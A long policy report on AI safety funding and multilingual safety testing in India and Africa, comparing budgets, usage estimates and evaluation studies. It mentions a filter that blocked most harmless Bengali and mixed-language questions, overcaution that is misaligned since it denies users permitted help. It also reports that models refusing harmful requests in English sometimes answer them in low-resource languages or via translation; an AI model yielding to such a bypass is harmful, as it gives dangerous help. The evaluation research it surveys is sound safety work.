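Digital Watch's summary of the launch mentions offers of infrastructure and data from companies such as Microsoft, but no budget for the network. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and keep it going. Masakhane works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. With little money, the network will have to focus on a few languages and uses where mistakes would do the most harm.

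The network has taken two sensible first steps, though neither involves testing an AI system. In May 2026 it announced a *Global South AI Safety Report*, which Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate are to chair and which it hopes to publish before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the report will cover how AI is spreading, which harms depend on local conditions and what infrastructure would reduce them. The network has also asked the United Nations' new forum on AI governance to support independent evaluation, so that governments don't have to rely on companies' accounts of their own products.

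Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. Coordination matters because each additional network takes up time that the same few people could spend on research. The Global Center's 13 staff, for example, help run the African Hub, the policymakers' network and the Global South Network, and they gave more than 70 talks in a year.

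### British and Canadian aid

The largest documented source of aid for this kind of work is AI for Development (AI4D), a programme of Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It runs from April 2024 to March 2029 and has a budget of £63.6 million (about $85 million), of which Britain is to provide £53 million. Britain planned to spend more than this five-year contribution on its own AI Security Institute in 2025–26 alone.

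By April 2025, one year into the five-year programme, Britain had paid out £6.46 million, or 12% of its share. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the programme's first annual review, reports 34 projects, three policy centres and 12 university laboratories in 11 African countries. Two of the laboratories, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, did not yet exist. When the African Hub opened in autumn 2025, the funders counted it as the twelfth laboratory, so at least one on the earlier list had presumably not opened or was no longer counted.

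The review divides spending into research and dissemination (86%), running the programme (4.9%) and indirect costs (9.1%), with no separate budget line for safety. The projects mostly promote the use of AI. They include a machine that identifies mosquitoes by the sound of their wings, air-pollution sensors in Johannesburg and help for growers of a Nigerian pepper.

The two grants closest to safety work fund the African Hub and a laboratory at the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi. The laboratory helps developers apply responsible AI principles to their products, and had taken on 13 developers by April 2025. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* puts the laboratory's grant at C$1.98 million over four years, or about $350,000 a year. If the Hub costs about the same, the two would take 3–4% of AI4D's budget. Adding a two-year, C$2.35 million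 network that works on biased training data, described in IDRC's *CIAIRN*, would raise the share to 5–6%. These estimates are rough, since the Hub's grant could be much larger or smaller and the network's money may come from elsewhere.

BESHTE, one of the programme's chatbots, shows why the Nairobi laboratory is useful. The University of Embu in Kenya built it to encourage young people to test for HIV. It chats in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang, and 500 students had used it by the time of the review. AI4D connected its makers with the laboratory's mentors only at that point, when the mentoring scheme had just begun. The review doesn't report any safety test of the chatbot, though a mistake about HIV could do serious harm. It also reports that its staff knew of no research on how well such mentoring works in Africa.

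AI4D measures success partly by counting the countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center produces this index with money from the same two funders. More than 150 researchers collected over 100,000 pieces of evidence for the second edition. But the index measures how countries govern AI, and a government could presumably raise its score by passing a good policy that nobody enforces. None of the programme's other indicators counts AI systems tested or dangerous failures found. Adding such an indicator would cost little and give grantees a reason to do more testing.

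Britain and Canada are also helping to fund a £2.75 million alliance to find out which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. Its researchers will run experiments, such as comparing people who use a tool with people who don't. These could reveal harm as well as benefit if the researchers look for it. For example, a trial of a tutoring chatbot that measures only exam results would not show whether the chatbot upset or misled pupils.

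Cuts to British aid now threaten this funding. *UK aid spending to 2029* (ICAI, 2026), a report by the official aid watchdog, projects that aid will fall by 42% between 2023 and 2027–28. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, Vota (2026) found only one budget line for digital technology in the FCDO's published plans, worth £70 million over three years. AI4D could absorb about half of it, though Vota could not confirm that the programme's money comes from that line. A newer FCDO programme, *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs*, will fund work on weather prediction, drug discovery and hardier crops. The safety projects could therefore lose funding even if Britain keeps paying for AI in poorer countries.

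More aid would not automatically produce more testing either. The review warns that a large influx of money could overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to manage it. IDRC was considering routing the money through larger intermediaries. This would help small groups that cannot meet a donor's accounting rules, though each intermediary would presumably keep some for its own costs.

### Independent groups and short grants

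The ILINA Program in Kenya and AI Safety South Africa train people to do safety research, and neither is part of a government. Their work is closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than that of most aid-funded projects. ILINA received $369,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, slightly more than the Nairobi laboratory receives from IDRC in a year. However, the laboratory's grant lasts four years, while the fund makes new funding decisions each round.

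Suppose a group has 12 months of funding and its main funder takes six to eight months to decide on a new grant. The group would have to reapply four to six months after the money arrived, before it had many results to report. It could offer staff only one-year contracts, and its director would spend much of that year raising money. An experienced researcher offered a permanent job in London would probably accept. The group would also struggle to repeat the same tests on each new version of a chatbot, which testers do to find out whether an update has made it worse. Neither ILINA nor AI Safety South Africa publishes figures on staff turnover, so the size of the problem is unknown.

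Some aid grants are just as short. IDRC's *AI and digital governance* describes a project covering India, the Middle East, South America and sub-Saharan Africa, with C$134,000 (about $94,000) for 12 months. That might pay for two or three researchers across four regions, and the grant would end around the time they got to know the officials they needed to work with.

A group can protect itself against cuts in aid by finding several funders. The Global Center has worked with the Gates Foundation, Luminate, Google and Meta as well as its British and Canadian funders. But some of its partners also build AI systems that Africans use, so it might hesitate to publish damaging test results for a partner's chatbot. Long grants from funders with no products to sell would remove this conflict of interest and help with staffing.

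### What small sums have built

The small projects have mostly trained people and produced policies and data. The Global Center trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and others in a year, and over 1,000 people registered for its free online course. In Ghana, an AI4D laboratory recorded people from different regions reading the same three scripts in English. Developers can use the recordings to check whether a speech system works with Ghanaian accents. Such a dataset costs little to copy and remains useful after the grant that paid for it ends.

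The stalled plans are mostly larger and depend on agreement between many governments. The Africa AI Fund needs dozens of governments to agree on who pays, while the African Hub needed two funders and a university that already had staff and offices. African officials have repeatedly shown interest in AI safety, so these requirements probably explain the difference in progress better than a lack of interest does. This also suggests that a donor with a few million dollars should add testers to a university laboratory before trying to create a new continental body.

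Small projects have not yet created much permanent testing capacity. Kenya has a cabinet committee, an envoy and an agreement with Anthropic, but no public body whose main job is to test AI systems. South Africa's Hub is the most promising candidate in Africa for building this capacity because its plans include technical tools as well as policy. Its funders could make it much more useful by paying for a few permanent testers after AI4D ends in March 2029.

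## How safety spending compares with the growth of AI use

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.6% of Indians aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, compared with 42.2% of Britons the same age, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). India has roughly 980 million people in that age group and Britain about 44 million, which gives about 172 million Indian users and 19 million British users. India's public budget line for AI safety averages ₹4.1 crore a year, or about a quarter of a rupee per Indian user. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £3.55 per British user. The comparison depends on uncertain user counts and on the debatable assumption that a country's safety budget should rise with its number of users.

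### How companies estimate AI use

Microsoft's estimate starts with usage data from Windows computers whose owners let the company collect it. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft multiplies the share of regular Windows users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude by the estimated share of working-age people who have a computer or tablet. It then adds phone users, based on the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtracts an estimate of the people who use both.

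Suppose 20% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 30% of its working-age people have a computer. Then 6% of working-age people are desktop AI users. If phones generate three times as much web traffic as computers, the method adds 18% for phones and subtracts about 1% for overlap, giving 23%. Most of that estimate depends on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use.

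Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check. The assumption matters more in India than in Britain because so many Indians go online only by phone. People without a computer tend to be poorer and may use AI less than the method assumes, but they also get free subscriptions through their phones, so the true Indian figure could be well above or below 17.6%.

The estimates are even less reliable for countries with little data, many of which are assigned a regional average. Nigeria has the same 10.1% as Niger, Mali and Ghana, so its figure is effectively a West African average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also notes greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

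In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that, by its own count, India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. In November its managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said that the country now had more weekly users than any other and that their number had doubled since January. OpenAI has not published the January figure, so the new total cannot be calculated from the doubling (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). If the January figure was close to 100 million, the total is now near 200 million.

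OpenAI also publishes data on what people use ChatGPT for. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages from accounts that individuals manage and excludes institutional accounts. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 education licences to Indian institutions. The sample therefore presumably excludes people using those licences.

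In Anthropic's September 2025 usage index, India ranked second in total Claude use, behind the United States, but its share of use was only 0.27 times its share of the working-age population. The index is now over a year old, and programmers make up a large part of Claude's users, so it is a poor guide to how Indian farmers or schoolchildren use AI.

None of these methods accurately counts people who share a phone. OpenAI presumably counts a family of five sharing one ChatGPT account as one user, and it may count a student with separate accounts for home and college as two. Free subscriptions inflate sign-ups, but they affect weekly counts only if people use them. Many people also use AI without visiting an AI site. For example, Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures probably don't include the pregnant women who consult the WhatsApp assistant that Jha and colleagues tested.

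Government AI systems can affect people who never use a chatbot. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. A farmer who sowed too early because of a wrong forecast would have been harmed by AI without counting as a user of it.

A Microsoft survey found that 32% of India's AI users run agents (programs that act on the user's behalf) in multi-step workflows, double the global average, according to Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026). The survey covers people who already use AI at work, a small and unusually skilled part of India's workforce. Still, an agent that can send an email or make a payment can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, so a count of users alone understates how much there is to test.

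### Growth in richer and poorer countries

The table shows Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI.

| Region or country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rise in percentage points | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global north | 22.9% | 27.5% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Global south, apparently including China | 13.1% | 15.4% | 2.3 | 18% |
| Britain | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% |
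| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.4 | 24% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% | 3.5 | 22% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | 2.4 | 21% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 3.8 | 20% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 0.9 | 12% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 1.0 | 6% |

In percentage points, AI use is growing more than twice as fast in the north as in the south, as Microsoft concludes. Microsoft's earlier report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), likewise found that the ten largest gains in late 2025 were all in high-income economies. Relative to each region's starting level, however, growth was almost the same.

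The south also gained about twice as many new users as the north, because about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live there. That proportion follows from Microsoft's averages for the north, the south and the world, and it fits only if Microsoft counts China in the south. Without China's roughly 980 million working-age people, the share of working-age people using AI in the south would have grown by about 22%, slightly faster than in the north. This estimate is rough, and Microsoft's data for China are among its weakest, but China's slow growth clearly lowers the southern average.

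A later Microsoft update, summarised in the Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (凤凰网, 2026), puts AI adoption among working-age people at 28.8% in the north and 16.2% in the south in the second quarter of 2026. The gap widened again, to 12.6 percentage points, although adoption grew by about 5% in relative terms in both regions over the quarter.

The number of new AI users is more useful for safety planning than the gap in usage between regions. Most people using AI for the first time already live in poorer countries, so a widening gap in percentage points does not necessarily mean that those countries have time to prepare.

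### Why use grew in India

Price is the most obvious reason. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month, then offered a free year to anyone who signed up from 4 November, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026). Telecom companies made similar offers with OpenAI's competitors. In July 2025, Bharti Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro. That October, Reliance Jio began offering 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan, starting with customers aged 18 to 25 on its unlimited 5G plans.

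Because of these offers, price has barely limited use so far. The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, just as Singh announced that the number of users had doubled. Most people who decline to pay can return to the ordinary free version, so the end of these subscriptions will probably affect OpenAI's revenue more than its user count. Singh told an Indian newspaper that converting users into paying subscribers was a challenge.

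Language support probably matters more for future growth. Singh expects the next users to depend on Hindi and regional languages, voice features, and products that work on cheap Android phones. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 25.9% to 37.1% in under a year. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to models' improved handling of Korean, along with government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where low-resource languages dominate use AI less, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

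Compared with its first 100 million users, India's next 100 million will therefore probably include more people who ask questions aloud, in languages such as Bhojpuri or Assamese, and fewer who can check an answer against an English website. If so, the work that testers need to do will grow faster than the number of users.

Other people have started using AI through government services. Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot run by India's agriculture ministry for farmers who receive income support, answers questions in 11 languages and had handled more than 9.5 million questions by 2025, according to the government. If the chatbot wrongly tells a farmer that a payment is not due, the farmer may never claim it. The ministry can fix such a mistake itself, without waiting for a company abroad to change its model.

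### AI investment by country

India's public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $108 million for 2026–27, while Britain has committed £1 billion over several years to public computing alone.

Company commitments are much larger. In 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain from 2025 to 2028 and $17.5 billion in India from 2026 to 2029. Google promised $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. OpenAI is to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity that could later grow to a gigawatt. These sums depend on the companies' future plans. They are also hard to assign to one country, since an American company may pay for a building in India and fill it with chips from Taiwan.

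Microsoft's commitments to Britain and India are easier to compare because they cover the same number of years. Per resident, the British commitment is about 35 times as large as the Indian one, while Britain's safety budget is about 4,000 times India's. India is much poorer and attracts less investment of every kind, but that explains only a small part of the difference in safety spending.

### Three measures of the gap

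The measures below compare public safety spending with AI use and AI spending. They leave out philanthropic grants and what companies spend on their own safety teams, so Britain's lead is probably larger than it appears here.

| Input | India | Britain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety money per year | ₹4.1 crore ($440,000) | £66m ($89m) | India's is a five-year average of planned money; Britain's is the plan for 2025–26 |
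| People aged 15 to 64 | about 980m | about 44m | small |
| Share using generative AI, early 2026 | 17.6% | 42.2% | larger for India, because of phones |
| Users implied by that share | about 172m | about 19m | as above |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | over 100m in February 2026 | no figure | one company's count of one product |
| Public money for computing | ₹4,563 crore over five years | £1bn | British period unclear |
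| Growth in share of users | 24% | 16% | first half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 |

*Safety spending per user* is a year's public spending on AI safety divided by the number of people who use AI. For India, ₹4.1 crore divided by 172 million users is ₹0.24, or about a quarter of a US cent. OpenAI's February figure of 100 million users would raise the result to ₹0.41, and 200 million users would lower it to ₹0.20. The result therefore varies by a factor of about two, depending on the estimate of users.

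Uncertainty about spending affects the per-user estimate more. If safety receives only its proportional share of the Mission's 2026–27 budget, about ₹2 crore, spending falls to ₹0.12 per user. Counting relevant work by other ministries could raise that figure several times, and a total of ₹20 crore would give ₹1.20 per user.

Britain's £66 million comes to £3.55 (about $4.80) for each of its 18.6 million users, roughly 1,900 times India's figure. No reasonable correction to the inputs removes this gap. Even if India really spent ₹20 crore, and a rupee bought four times as much as the exchange rate implies, the gap would still be about a hundredfold.

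However, equal spending per user would be a poor target. To match Britain, India would need to spend about ₹7,600 crore a year, almost three-quarters of the five-year outlay for the IndiaAI Mission. Testing whether a chatbot recognises an obstetric emergency costs the same for one million users as for 100 million, so a large country should be able to spend less per user.

The number of languages and uses is a better guide to how much testing India needs than the number of users. India's constitution lists 22 languages. Testing five sensitive uses in each (say health, farming, schooling, banking and welfare payments) would mean 110 combinations. Divided equally, ₹4.1 crore would provide about ₹3.7 lakh (₹370,000, or $4,000) a year for each combination. At the rates Hamna and colleagues paid, that would cover several thousand questions and graded answers. It would pay a researcher for only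 about two months, if a researcher costs ₹20 lakh a year. One researcher can oversee several languages, but the calculation suggests that India's budget is too small even before accounting for its huge number of users.

*Safety spending as a share of AI spending* shows how a government divides its money. India allocates 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's outlay to safety. Britain has no single comparable programme, but both governments publish figures for safety and public computing. Britain's plan gives the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, which is 19% of the combined total for the institute and the £1 billion for computing. India's share on the same basis is 0.45%.

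The British percentage overstates safety's share of all public AI spending, because the total leaves out research grants and government projects. The two British sums may also cover different years. But other British AI programmes would have to total about £50 billion to bring the share down to India's, which is implausible. Comparing each country's safety spending with its own AI spending avoids the problem of counting users and partly allows for India's lower income. However, the high price of processors distorts this comparison, as it does the Mission's ratio of compute spending to safety spending.

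Comparing *growth in safety spending with growth in users* gives a different result. Britain planned to cut its institute's budget by 9% in 2026–27, although its share of users had recently grown by 16%. The extra £120 million should reverse that cut. India does not publish yearly safety spending. If safety received a constant share of the Mission's money, safety spending would have grown by 25% between the revised budget for 2025–26 and the plan for 2026–27, about as fast as India's share of users.

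India does better than Britain on that calculation, but growth rates mean little when one country starts from almost nothing. The Mission had barely started in 2024–25, so its total spending rose about 42-fold by the revised budget for the following year. Until India has a few years of actual spending to compare, the growth measure can only show whether an already inadequate budget is falling further behind.

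Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown far faster than AI use. The funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose by about a quarter between early 2025 and mid-2026. Anyone who claims that safety funding has failed to keep up with use worldwide would therefore have to define safety more broadly or argue that funding was far too low to begin with. The case for more safety funding in India rests on how the money is distributed.

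### Spending where companies build models or where people use them

None of the three measures accounts for the protection that British spending gives users in other countries. When the AI Security Institute finds a dangerous ability in a model before release and the developer fixes it, Indians benefit as much as Britons. The institute's budget is about nine cents for each of the world's roughly one billion AI users.

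The United States shows why national ratios can mislead. Its testing centre has about $10 million a year for roughly 69 million users in the country, or about 15 cents per user, around one-thirtieth of the British figure. Yet Americans mostly use the same chatbots as the British and benefit from the same fixes. For risks that come from a model's abilities, safety depends on whether anyone competent tests the model in time and whether the developer acts on the results.

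On this view, additional money should go where it most improves those tests. Testers close to the developers can get early access, study a model's internal workings and talk to the engineers who can change it. A small Indian team without those advantages might only repeat work already done in London or San Francisco. This argument applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception of testers and loss of human control, because a country's language and institutions affect these dangers much less than they affect bad advice or fraud.

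The argument holds only if people use the models that the testers examined. Microsoft estimates that use of the free Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. British agreements with American developers do little for those users. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a later fix would not reach a hospital in Lusaka that was still running an old copy.

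A model can also pass its tests but fail as part of a larger system. A health chatbot combines a model with instructions, medical guidelines and a way of sending patients to a clinic. If the guidelines are American, the chatbot may recommend a drug that the local clinic doesn't stock. If it correctly tells a woman to go to hospital but gives her the phone number of a hospital that has closed, no improvement to the model will help. Addressing such failures requires spending money where people use the system. The same applies to unfair loan decisions, mistakes in welfare payments and farming advice that ignores local crops.

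Protecting people from AI fraud and deepfakes takes work by both developers and local institutions. A developer can limit how well its model imitates voices, but an Indian bank still has to decide whether to stop a payment when a fake call convinces an elderly customer that her grandson needs help, and the police need to recognise the fraud when she reports it. Britain's spending helps with the developer's part but not with the bank's or the police's.

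Refusals of dangerous requests are the hardest case to classify. Only the developer can fix them for everyone, but if a model refuses in English to explain how to make a pathogen and then explains it in Assamese, someone who knows Assamese has to discover that. Someone anywhere could exploit the weakness using translation software, so testing in either Guwahati or London protects people in both cities. Funders concerned only with catastrophic risks therefore have a reason to pay for some testing in India, even if they don't accept the wider definition of safety.

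The strongest reason to shift some money is that a small amount would make a large difference. Another $1 million a year would raise the British institute's budget by about 1% and more than triple India's average annual safety budget. A larger percentage increase does not guarantee more safety, and the IndiaAI Mission has spent its money slowly, so a sudden increase could go unused. But British testers have probably already tackled many of the most important problems they can find with their present methods, while most combinations of Indian languages and sensitive uses have had little or no testing. A funder could give the $1 million to a team that tests health chatbots in several Indian languages and compare its findings with those of a London team given the same amount.

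## How well AI systems are tested for the people who use them in the global south

Several recent AI models refuse plainly harmful requests in Hindi and Telugu about as reliably as in English. There is much less evidence on whether they give safe advice in those languages, and very little evidence of any kind for most languages of the global south. Innocent messages can also lead to dangerous mistakes. At the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman who says that her waters have broken. Digital Watch reports that in some local languages the phrase translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss the emergency.

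### Why safe behaviour in English may not carry over

Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text in many languages, which can be enough for it to write passable Telugu. Later they train it to prefer safe answers, using mostly English examples. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) argues that this leaves models with broad language ability but largely English safety training.

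*MPO* (2025) measured how well that training transfers. The researchers translated 100 English examples, each pairing a better and a worse answer to a safety-related question, into other languages and measured how strongly three models preferred the better answer. The preference was weaker in lower-resource languages, and where it was weaker the models tended to fail more often. The researchers used Google Translate, so garbled sentences may explain some of the weakness.

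Translation causes similar problems in safety tests, most of which start from English. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed consist entirely of material written by native speakers. One project they describe had errors in 71% of its Bengali translations until it added a refining step, which cut the rate to 12%. Even an accurate translation can be a poor test. In a joint exercise by government safety institutes, one Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was the parent of someone called Mika, which few Telugu speakers would ask. The model replied with nonsense about a film star, which was harmless but didn't show whether the model would protect a Telugu speaker's private details.

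Testers also rely on a second model to grade the answers, because human grading is slow. How well this works depends on the task. For *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o classified answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Its agreement with human graders was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.67. Rating the quality of health advice is much harder. Hamna and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between automated and human ratings of answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The two automated graders' ratings correlated at 0.40 with each other, so adding a second grader would mostly repeat the errors of the first.

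Many people in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence, but 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review make no allowance for dialect or mixed language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on African and other low-resource languages, quotes an earlier finding that safeguards "weaken sharply" on such input. Safeguards can also become too strict. In a study that Mustafa and Wu cite, a type of filter that treats unfamiliar text as suspicious blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless mixed-language questions. That filter would score well on a test that counted only dangerous answers, even though hardly anyone could use a chatbot behind it.

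### Which languages safety research covers

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for language technology. There were five more English-only papers than papers on other languages in 2020, and 83 more in 2024. Some of that increase reflects the field's growth, since the gap would widen even if the ratio stayed constant. The sample also leaves out companies' technical reports and most machine-learning conferences. Still, the count shows that research in other languages was not catching up while chatbots spread to people who speak them.

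In Mustafa and Wu's review of benchmarks published up to 2026, only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks it included. Researchers therefore know how to collect good data in these languages but have mostly used it to measure what models can do. The review's finer scores are less dependable, because when a second person independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two scorers agreed exactly only 51% of the time.

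Neither review's totals show how thin the coverage is for particular languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category, which hides the difference between Swahili, now included in several tests, and languages included in none. Even Bengali, with about 230 million native speakers, often counts as low-resource.

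Institutions and money partly explain the pattern. Only three of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on mixed language or dialect, and two of those come from Singapore, where the government invests in AI safety. Building AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions and an outside funder.

Carefully prepared data can make up for some of the shortage of text. In a competition to detect hate speech, the best system scored higher in Bodo, a small language of north-east India, than in English. The organisers thought this was partly due to the quality of the Bodo data, on which the human labellers had agreed more often. Funders can pay for a useful test in Bodo even while there is little Bodo text online.

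### What recent tests found

*All Languages Matter*, an early study from 2023, tested four widely used models in ten languages and found them less safe outside English. In MultiJail, another early test, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

The gap has since narrowed, at least for direct requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, eight each in Swahili and Bengali, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and five in Tagalog. Across the five other languages, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe, a smaller gap with English than researchers had measured on GPT-4 in late 2023. The English result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%, because the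 sample was only 75 requests. The figures for single languages are also rough, because both the translation and the grading were automated. The test ran on one consumer computer in about two hours, so almost any university could repeat it.

The institutes' joint test used more people and better translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 without identifying which model received which score. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to manipulation. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English.

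The choice of model often mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the better model scored about eight points lower in English than in its best language. Resistance to manipulation was the weakest area overall. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. These results come from a single run in each language, with few graders.

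Automated grading in the joint test was unreliable in some languages, and the amount of text available in a language doesn't explain which ones. Automated grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, but on no more than 5% of Kiswahili answers. Errors were most common when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In Telugu, these errors could have changed a model's result by more than results usually differ between languages.

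A country can take part in such a test without becoming able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined Kenya's role in the exercise. Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but Singapore chose the models and built the tools. There is no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the test. Kenya could still repeat it with some computing power and paid staff, because anyone can download these two models.

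India's IT ministry has published its own test suite. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) builds on the British institute's free software and covers facts, social bias, harmful requests and cultural knowledge. The ministry tested five modest-sized models with published weights. All five refused all 50 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali.

A perfect score for all five models probably also means that the requests were too easy. They were for obviously criminal help, so the test cannot distinguish a good model from an excellent one. The suite first grades answers by keyword and sends unclear cases to another small model, which might miss harmful detail that follows a warning. The result is therefore good evidence that the models recognise blunt requests in four Indian languages, but little evidence about how they handle subtler ones.

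The same five models scored from 20% to 100% on India's digital public services. This part of the suite covers Aadhaar, the national identity system; UPI, the instant payment system; digital lending; and the government's translation platform. A model should refuse to help forge an Aadhaar document but explain how to enrol for a real one. A low score could result from helping fraudsters or from turning away honest users, and these problems need opposite fixes. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did better here than larger foreign models. A general test of refusals would not have revealed these differences, because people outside India have little reason to write questions about Aadhaar.

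*IndicSafe* reports the most alarming headline figures. Native speakers translated 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, and the researchers classed 18.7% of the 60,000 answers from ten models as unsafe. Two small, old models account for much of this, with unsafe rates of 49.5% and 45.5%. The other eight averaged about 11.5%, which is still substantial for prompts about caste, religion and health.

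*IndicSafe* also reports that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict. If each of the 12 versions independently had an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. Some mismatches will be grading errors, and others will be between a refusal and a safe answer, both harmless. The figure shows that models are inconsistent, but not that they are unsafe nearly 90% of the time.

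*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, is the largest Indian exercise and measured the everyday usefulness of 17 models. It expanded the earlier health pilot to 11 languages (including Indian English), four subjects and 23,785 questions. The researchers consulted 14 civil-society groups and collected about 150,000 human judgements. Human graders rated 14 of the models individually, giving them an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 3. Hindi answers averaged 2.65 and Indian English answers 2.61, while Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi answers scored lower.

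GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025, finished last of the 14 models, scoring 2.43 compared with 2.68 for the leader, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3. Graders marked GPT-5 down particularly for its language. The gap is small, and the result may partly reflect style, but it shows that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to what Indian users will think of its answers.

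*Samiksha* cannot show that the best-rated answers were correct. Graders in the pilot found it hard to judge medical facts, so the full study instead asked graders whether they would trust an answer. A fluent, confident answer about insulin could be rated highly even if it was wrong. Expert reviewers checked some answers, but a safety test would need many more such checks.

### What a reliable test in Kannada would cost

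A health test in Kannada, a southern Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, shows how the costs of testing add up. Most of the steps described here come from a pilot by Hamna and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed five health groups about what people ask and what a bad answer looks like, then sorted the topics into themes. Five Kannada speakers wrote 270 questions and adapted 260 more from real chatbot logs. One question came from a person with diabetes who disliked taking tablets and wanted to control the disease without them.

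An AI system could answer that question with pleasant advice about diet and exercise that scores well for clarity and helpfulness but leads the patient to stop taking the tablets. A safety test therefore also needs doctors to write down, before anyone sees the answers, what would make an answer to each question dangerous. Kannada speakers then judge whether each answer is clear and fits local life, and doctors check the doubtful answers along with a random sample of the rest.

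The table shows the estimated cost of testing three models this way. The pay rates for questions and judgements come from the pilot, and the other rates are assumptions.

| Step | People | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | five health groups | ₹100,000 | ₹20,000 each; the pilot paid them nothing |
| Writing and adapting 530 questions | five Kannada speakers | ₹5,300 | ₹10 each |
| Collecting 1,590 answers | – | ₹10,000 | allowance for model access |
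| Judging every answer three times | about eight Kannada speakers | ₹95,400 | ₹20 each |
| Medical check of 500 answers | two doctors | ₹125,000 | five minutes per answer each, at ₹1,500 an hour |
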